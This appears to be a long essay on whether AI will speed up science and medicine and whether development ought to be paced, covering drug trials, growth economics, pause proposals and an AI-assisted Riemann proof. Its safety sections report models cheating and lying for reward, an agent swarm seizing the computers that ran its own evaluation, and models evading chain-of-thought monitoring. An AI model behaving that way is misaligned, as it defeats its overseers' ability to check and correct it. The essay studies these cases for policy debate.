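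COVID vaccines are an unusually favourable example of fast development. Tens of thousands of people volunteered, the virus was so common that enough of the unvaccinated group soon fell ill to show whether the vaccines worked, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait to see whether their volunteers' memories fail. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing will need quicker tests, and he hopes AI will produce cell models or simulations good enough for this. Nobody has yet shown that such a simulation can replace a long trial in people.

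A better reply to the example is that it shows how long one drug takes, not how many arrive each year. If AI put ten times as many good candidates into trials at once, approvals would come ten times as often after the first seven years, provided that hospitals, volunteers and money kept pace. Choosing better candidates would also help. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI reduced that to half, approvals would rise fivefold even if each trial took just as long. This is the strongest case for speed in medicine, and researchers can test it against trial results.

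### Weak links

Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In an example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Charles Jones has been on several sides of this question, since he also co-wrote the paper on falling research productivity and the one behind Anthropic's scenarios.

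A simple formula shows how hard the weak links hold growth back. Say that AI makes some tasks unlimited and free, and that those tasks used to account for a share *s* of the value of everything produced. If other tasks stay as they are, and tasks can replace one another about as well as Korinek and colleagues assume, then total output grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The same arithmetic applies to the drug, where *s* is the five-twelfths of the time that AI removes. Output doubles if *s* is 50%, rises tenfold at 90%, and rises a hundredfold at 99%. Progress would therefore look disappointing for a long time, then speed up sharply once machines had taken over nearly all the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks replace one another even less easily,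 which makes the early gains smaller.

Their evidence comes from past automation, which produced about half of economic growth so far, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave. Automation contributed this much because machines keep improving faster than people do at the same work, by at least 3 percentage points a year. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave at least 5 points on a slightly different measure. They still call their numbers preliminary.

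Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary a good deal with their assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their paper as forecasting 4% more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that growth will be at least 30% by then, because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how soon *s* gets close to one.

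Amodei replies that researchers don't have to speed up a weak link if they can work around it. The history of DNA sequencing supports him. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 two decades later, mostly because engineers replaced the old method with new ones.

But drug development over the same period supports the economists. In a 2012 study in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Sequencing, chemical screening and computing all became far cheaper during that time, so faster tools do not guarantee faster cures. Accelerationists can answer that those tools only supplied data and candidates, whereas an AI scientist would also choose between them, and that bad choices make drug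 development so expensive. The history of earlier tools can't settle that question.

Jones also warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may hasten the harms, which complicates the case for speed. Someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman at software but mediocre at everything else might not cure any diseases, but it could still help a criminal hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

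### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain the delay differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, when people change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest. The first factory owners to install electric motors gained little from them for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformation of the economy to take decades too.

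*Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) suggests that AI could make science worse. It points out that the number of published papers has grown enormously while progress has not. If the hard part is deciding which results to believe and build on, AI that produces papers faster will give researchers more to evaluate without helping them evaluate it.

Current figures give evidence of both fast and slow AI adoption. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports an index from the payments company Ramp, in which the share of businesses paying for AI rose by 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. That monthly rise is slow, but the share passed half less than four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, whereas electricity took far longer to reach half of all factories. Ramp counts its own customers, who may not be typical. Clark himself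 expects AI to spread "more slowly" than most people assume.

The same article reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue against forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll lists five conditions for such an explosion in growth. AI would have to spread faster than automation ever has and start improving itself. People would have to keep buying whatever AI made cheap, and demand would have to be high enough to absorb all the new output. Companies would have to avoid any major AI-related cyber incident that destroyed trust. He thinks people in the industry expect an explosion because they extrapolate from what they see around them. Software is unusually easy to automate because a programmer can check within minutes whether the code runs.

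Amodei has a fair answer for medicine. Drugs are slow to develop, but doctors generally prescribe them once they are approved, so medicine may not need the long reorganisation that electricity required. A research laboratory can also adopt AI without waiting for insurers or steelworks to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts for the whole economy than against forecasts for science, where trials and experiments slow progress more than reluctant managers do.

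### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Drugs go through three phases of human trials before approval. In phase 1, doctors mainly check whether a drug is safe, often in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2 they look for signs that it works in patients, and in phase 3 they test whether it works in hundreds or thousands of patients. "AI-designed" is a loose label, because in some cases software proposed both the biological target and the molecule, and in others it only picked an existing compound from a list.

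*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical average of roughly 40 to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, about the same rate drug companies achieved without AI. With only ten results, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74%.

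The phase 1 figure suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. That saves money, but phase 2 is where most drugs fail, usually because the biologists' theory of the disease was wrong. Several individual trials show how mixed the results have been since:

| Drug and developer | Condition | Phase and participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase 2a, 91 | Safe, but failed to reduce itching and inflammation (2023) |
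| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2, 62 | Safe; early promise on brain scans did not last, and Recursion dropped the drug (2025) |
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 2a, 71 | Lung capacity improved at the highest dose (2025) |
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Phase 3, about 1,800 in two trials | Cleared skin better than a placebo did (2025) |

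Rentosertib is the best evidence that AI can contribute to the whole process, because Insilico used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. A drug for a disease that kills over several years needs a longer and much larger trial.

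Zasocitinib has been tested in far more patients, but it gives weaker evidence about AI. Chemists found the molecule largely with software that simulates the physics of how drugs bind, helped by machine learning, and designed it to target a protein that drug companies already knew was important in psoriasis. It shows that computation can produce an excellent drug for a known target. At the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI designed from the start.

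None of these drugs came from the frontier models of 2026, since a molecule that reaches phase 3 today left the laboratory years ago. The poor phase 2 record therefore doesn't show that current AI is bad at biology, but nobody has clinical evidence that it is good either.

### What the 2026 claims rest on

Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion lists several announcements about biology that AI companies made in 2026. They include apparent progress by Claude towards a treatment for food allergies, and what Smith calls a possible breakthrough treatment for neurodegenerative disease from OpenAI, though OpenAI claims less in the passage he quotes.

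OpenAI divided the brain research among thousands of agents running on GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology. The agents worked through an existing dataset on how different kinds of mouse brain cell respond when scientists disable particular genes. Each agent took one disabled gene, analysed how the cells had responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. The team then combined the reports into an atlas that links genes, effects on cells, publications and possible mechanisms. OpenAI estimated that people would need several months to a year to do the same analysis one gene at a time.

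It also reported that the agents reproduced findings human analysts had already made, and that their judgements of which results were new and valuable agreed with those of experts who rated them blind. These checks suggest that the agents can sort leads sensibly, but they do not test whether the new explanations are true. OpenAI says the findings will help scientists choose the experiments needed to find out. The work relies on mouse cells and expert ratings. OpenAI describes the results as leads for understanding brain disease, and no patient has received a treatment based on them.

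This is good evidence for Smith's mechanism of reading the whole literature, since a task that would have taken months no longer does. In the drug example, saving a year out of 12 would give a speed-up of 12 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Reading the literature this way will be worth much more if the leads are better than those people would have chosen, which nobody will know until someone tests them.

### Signs that the bottlenecks are giving way

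Phase 2 trial results would be much stronger evidence for sceptics than more code, papers or drug candidates, which they already expect AI to produce. If 60% of AI-designed drugs succeed in these trials, against a historical rate of about 30%, around 20 completed trials should normally be enough to show the improvement. If the true rate is only 40%, it would take about 170 trials, and companies could keep claiming a revolution for years before anyone could check.

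Shorter trials would be the next evidence to look for, especially for diseases that progress slowly, where no epidemic supplies quick results. For example, a regulator might let a cell model or simulation replace a stage of human testing after it had correctly predicted the results of trials still under way. That would support Amodei's claim that intelligence finds ways around physical limits more strongly than another fast vaccine approval would.

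Drug approvals would take longer to increase. The FDA has recently approved about 50 new drugs a year, and a tenfold acceleration would eventually raise that to hundreds. Because clinical trials take years, approvals could stay flat until the early 2030s even if Amodei is right about how much AI will speed up laboratory work. If they are still flat in 2040, after AI has done most of the laboratory work for a decade, the economists will have been right that weak links limit the pace of discovery.

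## The case for putting safeguards first or in step

Jones's warning that AI may speed up harms before it speeds up cures is also a reason to prepare before going faster. Advocates of preparation agree that developers are moving too quickly, but they want very different policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait two or three months before using a new model to help build the next one.

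### What nobody can undo

Most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. If people delay a benefit from AI, they can still have it later.
2. If AI causes an existential catastrophe, nobody can undo it.
3. The same general ability produces both the benefits and the danger.
4. So developers should hold that ability back until the safeguards are good enough.

Step 1 is true of humanity but not of the people who die waiting, so it weakens as the delay lengthens.

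Step 2 of the argument applies in full only to extinction or a takeover that people could never reverse. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from that, though at great cost, so it has to be weighed against AI's benefits like any other large loss.

Step 3 is convincing for frontier models, because the knowledge a system needs to design a vaccine includes much of what it would need to design a virus. It is less convincing for narrow software. Yudkowsky himself wrote in Time in 2023 that he might exempt from a ban an AI trained only on biology, if it had not been trained on internet text and could not talk or plan. If such systems could find most of the cures people want, those cures would not have to wait for safeguards. This approach works less well for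 unforeseen discoveries, because nobody knows which narrow system to train for them.

Even if all three steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the delay makes AI safer. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20% whenever someone builds superintelligence, and governments impose a two-year pause in which nobody improves the safeguards. The chance is still 20% afterwards, and people have gone without the benefits for two years.

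Amodei thinks the six-month pause that an open letter demanded in 2023 would have come too early to help alignment research much. The models of the time couldn't deceive anyone in a sustained way, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also spend the time on testing, running AI companies more reliably, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

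He is probably too dismissive of 2023. Legislators can write a law, and engineers can make a data centre harder to steal from, without a deceptive model to study. Both jobs were still unfinished in late 2026.

### A ban with no date for its end

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a year or two would achieve very little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers don't choose a model's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the model ends up with whatever drives happened to produce good scores. Evolution similarly favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with drives nobody chose could kill people without hating them, simply because it wanted the energy and materials they need to live. *The Problem*, a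 briefing from the institute, calls building a superintelligence with the wrong goals "lethally dangerous".

Many researchers accept the first part of this argument. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also describes AI as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Unlike most of them, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers will get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failure, but they can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to overpower them. The methods would then have to work the first time on a system that could. More testing on weak systems helps only if its lessons carry over to stronger ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they won't.

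They therefore want a treaty under which governments would monitor every large collection of AI chips. They suggest limiting anyone not under supervision to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. Publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient would be illegal. If a country broke the treaty by building a large data centre, the others would have to be willing to destroy it.

Their argument for caution is much stronger than their argument that extinction is nearly certain. Training plausibly produces goals nobody chose, but it is far less clear that those goals must be bad enough to kill everyone, or that failures in weaker systems will teach developers too little. Even so, someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% might support the ban.

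Opponents worry that a temporary limit will become permanent. Some temporary limits have lasted, while others have been lifted. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reassess the decision by 1990, but the suspension is still in force. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed the work after meeting the next year at Asilomar in California to draw up safety rules. Officials later relaxed most of the rules as the feared accidents did not happen.

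The biologists wanted to return to their experiments, whereas many governments came to oppose whaling altogether. AI companies would have strong reasons to press for an end to a ban, so it probably wouldn't last through neglect alone. But the biologists also had a workable idea of what made an experiment safe. There is still no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is safe, and a ban that depends on one could last for decades.

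### Slowing down while it is still possible to stop

Paul Christiano wants developers to slow down soon so that they can stop later if they have to. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, and he led safety work at the US government's AI agency until 2026. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke only for himself when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November.

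In a text published with Wiblin, Christiano warns of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that even an American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during the takeover or soon after.

His best-known estimate of the chance of a takeover, "something like a coin flip", is conditional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two more estimates in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

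| Event | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | About 50% | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Well above 10% if developers go at full speed |
| Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | Nobody slows down |

Christiano hopes and expects that people will be more careful than the coin flip assumes, though he thinks the risk will stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says all these figures are his opinion, unsupported by any model or record of similar events. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. In *Driverless*, the journalist Paul Wells (2026) summed up the message as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because a person's most likely cause of death can still be improbable.

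Christiano's reasoning starts from how developers train models, which is by rewarding high scores. Models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more skilfully. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the attack developed much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to seize full control.

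That is a large exception. Mowshowitz shares most of Christiano's fears but lists several ways a stronger swarm might still do little lasting harm. It might collect its reward and stop seeking control, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it. The attack is good evidence that agents can organise themselves to break rules, but much weaker evidence about whether they would try to hold on to power.

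Christiano's case for slowing now rests mainly on the risk of theft. A company's staff might realise that they can no longer trust its rapidly improving AI and want to stop. But if a foreign government had already stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and was continuing with less care, stopping would give that government the lead. The company would therefore carry on with a model it didn't trust.

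He therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how they train models, until they can protect their weights and research secrets (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He sees no sign that progress will slow by itself within four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

This gives the delay a purpose and a condition for ending it, which many calls for a pause lack. But the condition may be very hard to meet. Mowshowitz thinks it is impossible to protect a model from a determined state once it runs on the servers of several cloud companies, and that protecting it would be only somewhat easier if it never left its developer. If he is right, companies might have to keep their strongest models to themselves, and most people would have to wait longer for the benefits.

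### Learning safety by building AI

Some researchers reply that developers learn to make AI safe by building it. Pachocki's essay provides good evidence for this, even though he wants companies to slow down. He says most concrete progress on alignment has been closely linked to progress in AI generally. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, which developers could not have used before they had models that reason in words.

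The method is, roughly, to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which can reveal a plan to cheat. Developers reward the model for good results but don't reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning. So developers are losing, as models become more capable, a way to check them that earlier gains in capability made possible. People who want to learn by building have to show that developers will find new safety methods faster than old ones fail.

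People could still learn at a slower pace. Researchers could spend years studying the models they already have, and companies could keep selling them. Learning from mistakes also requires people to survive them, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt would happen.

Pachocki says no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". He wants those bars to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

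In the same essay he says that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He doesn't claim that this is right for the field as a whole, but his reasoning suggests that voluntary slowdowns will be fragile, since each company has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face attack had made him fear what a stronger swarm could do. In September 2026 he proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI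 would do the same.

By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was asking for legislation. His outline has five parts, which Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* and Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* describe in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of their models, and independent auditors would check the assessments.
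- They would test new models before deployment and submit to audits.
- They would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could judge whether safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, they could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend this period considerably.
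- The law would pace frontier development as a whole.

Amodei would let American states pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

The waiting period, the most original of these ideas, would limit the number of rounds of improvement in a year but not how much each one achieves. If each new model must wait 90 days before it can help build a better one, about four rounds fit into a year. A 60-day wait allows six. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and that allows 26. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many slightly improved models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, so the law would need to define that word well.

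Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei reportedly calls this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is still short compared with the year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

In September, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but expected research to continue at the same speed. He thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

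Holding back a release can prevent misuse, but it doesn't address Amodei's two main fears. A model can help build its successor without being released, and it can attack another company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Amodei also objects to leaving the decision to each company, saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

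Other critics fear that Amodei's proposed law would concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but doesn't address how to control the officials who could halt it. He also expects the largest companies to use their many lawyers to write the rules and shut out competitors.

The worry about officials is serious, because a single agency could keep extending the waiting period. A time limit that only legislators could renew would help. The worry about competitors is weaker for now, because very few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, with or without the law. Moving fast can also concentrate power. Pachocki warns that a few people with a large computer may soon be able to do what once took thousands of experts.

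Amodei's outline also has critics who want stricter rules. Mowshowitz supports most of it, but argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could easily satisfy the letter of a risk-assessment law while ignoring its purpose. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China agreed to stop.

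### What if China keeps going?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call in September with the words "whoever wins AI wins". If a rival will build the same systems anyway, a country that slows down still faces the danger and also loses its lead. Christiano concedes part of this, and told his audience that not using AI when others do carries risks.

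The United States has some room to slow down. Amodei estimates that its leading companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead could easily absorb a six-week delay, but a slowdown of a year or two could use it all up. To extend the lead, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and protect American models from theft and copying.

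Some forecasters think the lead would shrink more slowly than this. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview in which their guest argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing one also slows the other. He would have the United States regulate its own companies first, perhaps by requiring them to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research, and then invite China to match it. His argument is plausible while Chinese companies are following, but it gives little indication of how fast they would progress once they had caught up.

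Amodei's proposals also conflict with each other. Chip restrictions may give Washington more time, but they make it harder to persuade Beijing that a joint slowdown is about safety. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

American AI companies can't easily slow down together without a law. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Legislation would solve that problem but takes time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politicians to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

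Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want to pass an AI bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, a policy he called differential technological development. Even if nobody can stop a technology for good, governments and funders can influence which technologies arrive first.

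The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive in the end. Suppose advanced AI and engineered pathogens each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a good vaccine system would remove the danger from pathogens. The chance of surviving both technologies is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if the pathogens come before the vaccines, and 90% if the vaccines come first.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which identifies three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous in itself, as alignment methods do for AI. Defensive technologies limit the damage it can do, as vaccines do against an engineered virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

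The principle doesn't always favour slowing AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that it might be better to build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, because a well-aligned one could protect people from them. Pachocki similarly calls defence against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. He thinks companies have a short time to use today's best models to repair the world's software before attackers get equally good ones. He adds that this doesn't justify recklessness.

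Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this case for people who like technology and distrust central control. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up inventions that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, better vaccines and air filters that remove germs from buildings. He called this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. Ordinary people can own many of these defences, which therefore protect them against overbearing governments and companies as well as criminals.

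Like Christiano, Buterin wants a way to slow AI in place before it is needed. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested building a "soft pause" into industrial AI chips, in case making companies liable for harm was not enough. The chips would need new signatures from international bodies every week to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could withhold the signatures and cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

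These proposals all require someone to decide in advance which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. That is fairly easy for an air filter, which can trap a virus that no one has described, but much harder for research into better reasoning, which might help both cancer researchers and weapons developers.

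## What AI has discovered so far

AI's clearest discoveries up to the end of 2026 are in mathematics, and nearly all answer questions mathematicians had already asked, many of them decades old. Some of the proofs used methods specialists had not expected. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system produced a concept on the scale of Maxwell's electromagnetic waves, though a few results may contain smaller new ideas.

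### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1896 mathematicians proved a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number. The true count can be above or below the estimate, and mathematicians wanted to know by how much. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Bernhard Riemann had already linked this question to the zeta function. This function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that all its other zeros lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, where the first coordinate is ½.

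If he was right, the primes stay as close to the estimate as possible. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million, and it is actually off by about 38,000. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many zeros, so checking them individually could never prove the hypothesis.

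On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had made with an unreleased version of Claude. He published no paper, but released the argument as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive held 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The code also covers a generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, which describe narrower groups of primes, such as those ending in 7.

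People had anticipated an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but hardly anyone expected it so soon. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters still predicted 2035 a week before the announcement.

### What the computers checked

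The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing, but the timing was a good reason to want outside checks.

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model thought of the steps. Mathematicians therefore didn't need to trust Claude or read 17 million lines. They did need to rule out other ways of being fooled. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four of these eight days earlier, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Volunteers worked through his list in about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported the results:

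1. The formal statement might not be the real hypothesis. Alpöge had used a definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which specialists had vetted.
2. The code might not run. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code might prove a subtly different theorem. Two independent tools found that its theorem matched Mathlib's exactly.
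4. The kernel might have a bug that lets a false proof through. Several other checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted the proof too. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added any extra assumptions. Maier writes that a few slower checks were still running on 22 November, but none had rejected the proof. James Maynard of Oxford, who won a Fields Medal for his work on primes, put his confidence at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

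A human-written proof appeared on the same day and fared worse. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Masullo said the draft was far from ready.

The certification leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test, which is rare for AI companies' claims.

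### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge is the main source for how he and Claude divided the work, which ran from 6 October to 16 November. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, who had settled a similar question in a simpler setting, where the task was to find an upper limit on the number of points on a curve.

Stepanov's trick was to build a polynomial that vanishes at every one of those points, and vanishes many times over. The polynomial (*x* − 3)⁵, for instance, vanishes five times over at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *d* can vanish at most *d* times in total, so if it vanishes *m* times at each point, then

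number of points ≤ *d* ÷ *m*

A large *m* gives a tight limit. Mathematicians detect this repeated vanishing by differentiating the polynomial. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method did not extend to the primes.

Alpöge had worked out a toy problem that combined two different ideas, one of them new, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. There they tried to imitate repeated vanishing with a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which would mean a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge picked this suggestion as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

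Reports differ over who proposed the chain. Maier credits Claude, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude only with its length. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that his toy problem "led us" to examine such chains, which leaves the question open. He says that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

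An earlier attempt suggests how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, though he may also have had a stronger model. In August, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. None of its first 650 ideas led to a proof, but the model improved a related result, raising the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Sumner's result is arguably the better example of an AI system finding something its user had not asked for.

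The theorem answers a question that had already been posed, but its proof may be more surprising. In March, Tao said that mathematicians value the hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to make such a connection, but it will take longer to judge whether it also contains a new type of mathematics.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

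In his note, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he apologised, saying the figure was a joke he had not expected people to take literally. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as admitting that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter versions that prove the same theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

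Rubinstein is also trying to explain the argument in ordinary mathematics, with help from Claude and two rival AI systems. His second draft runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises his outline. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. Together, those conditions can force a number to be 0. For example, 0 is the only whole number between 0 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024. Stepanov's limit on vanishing works in much the same way.

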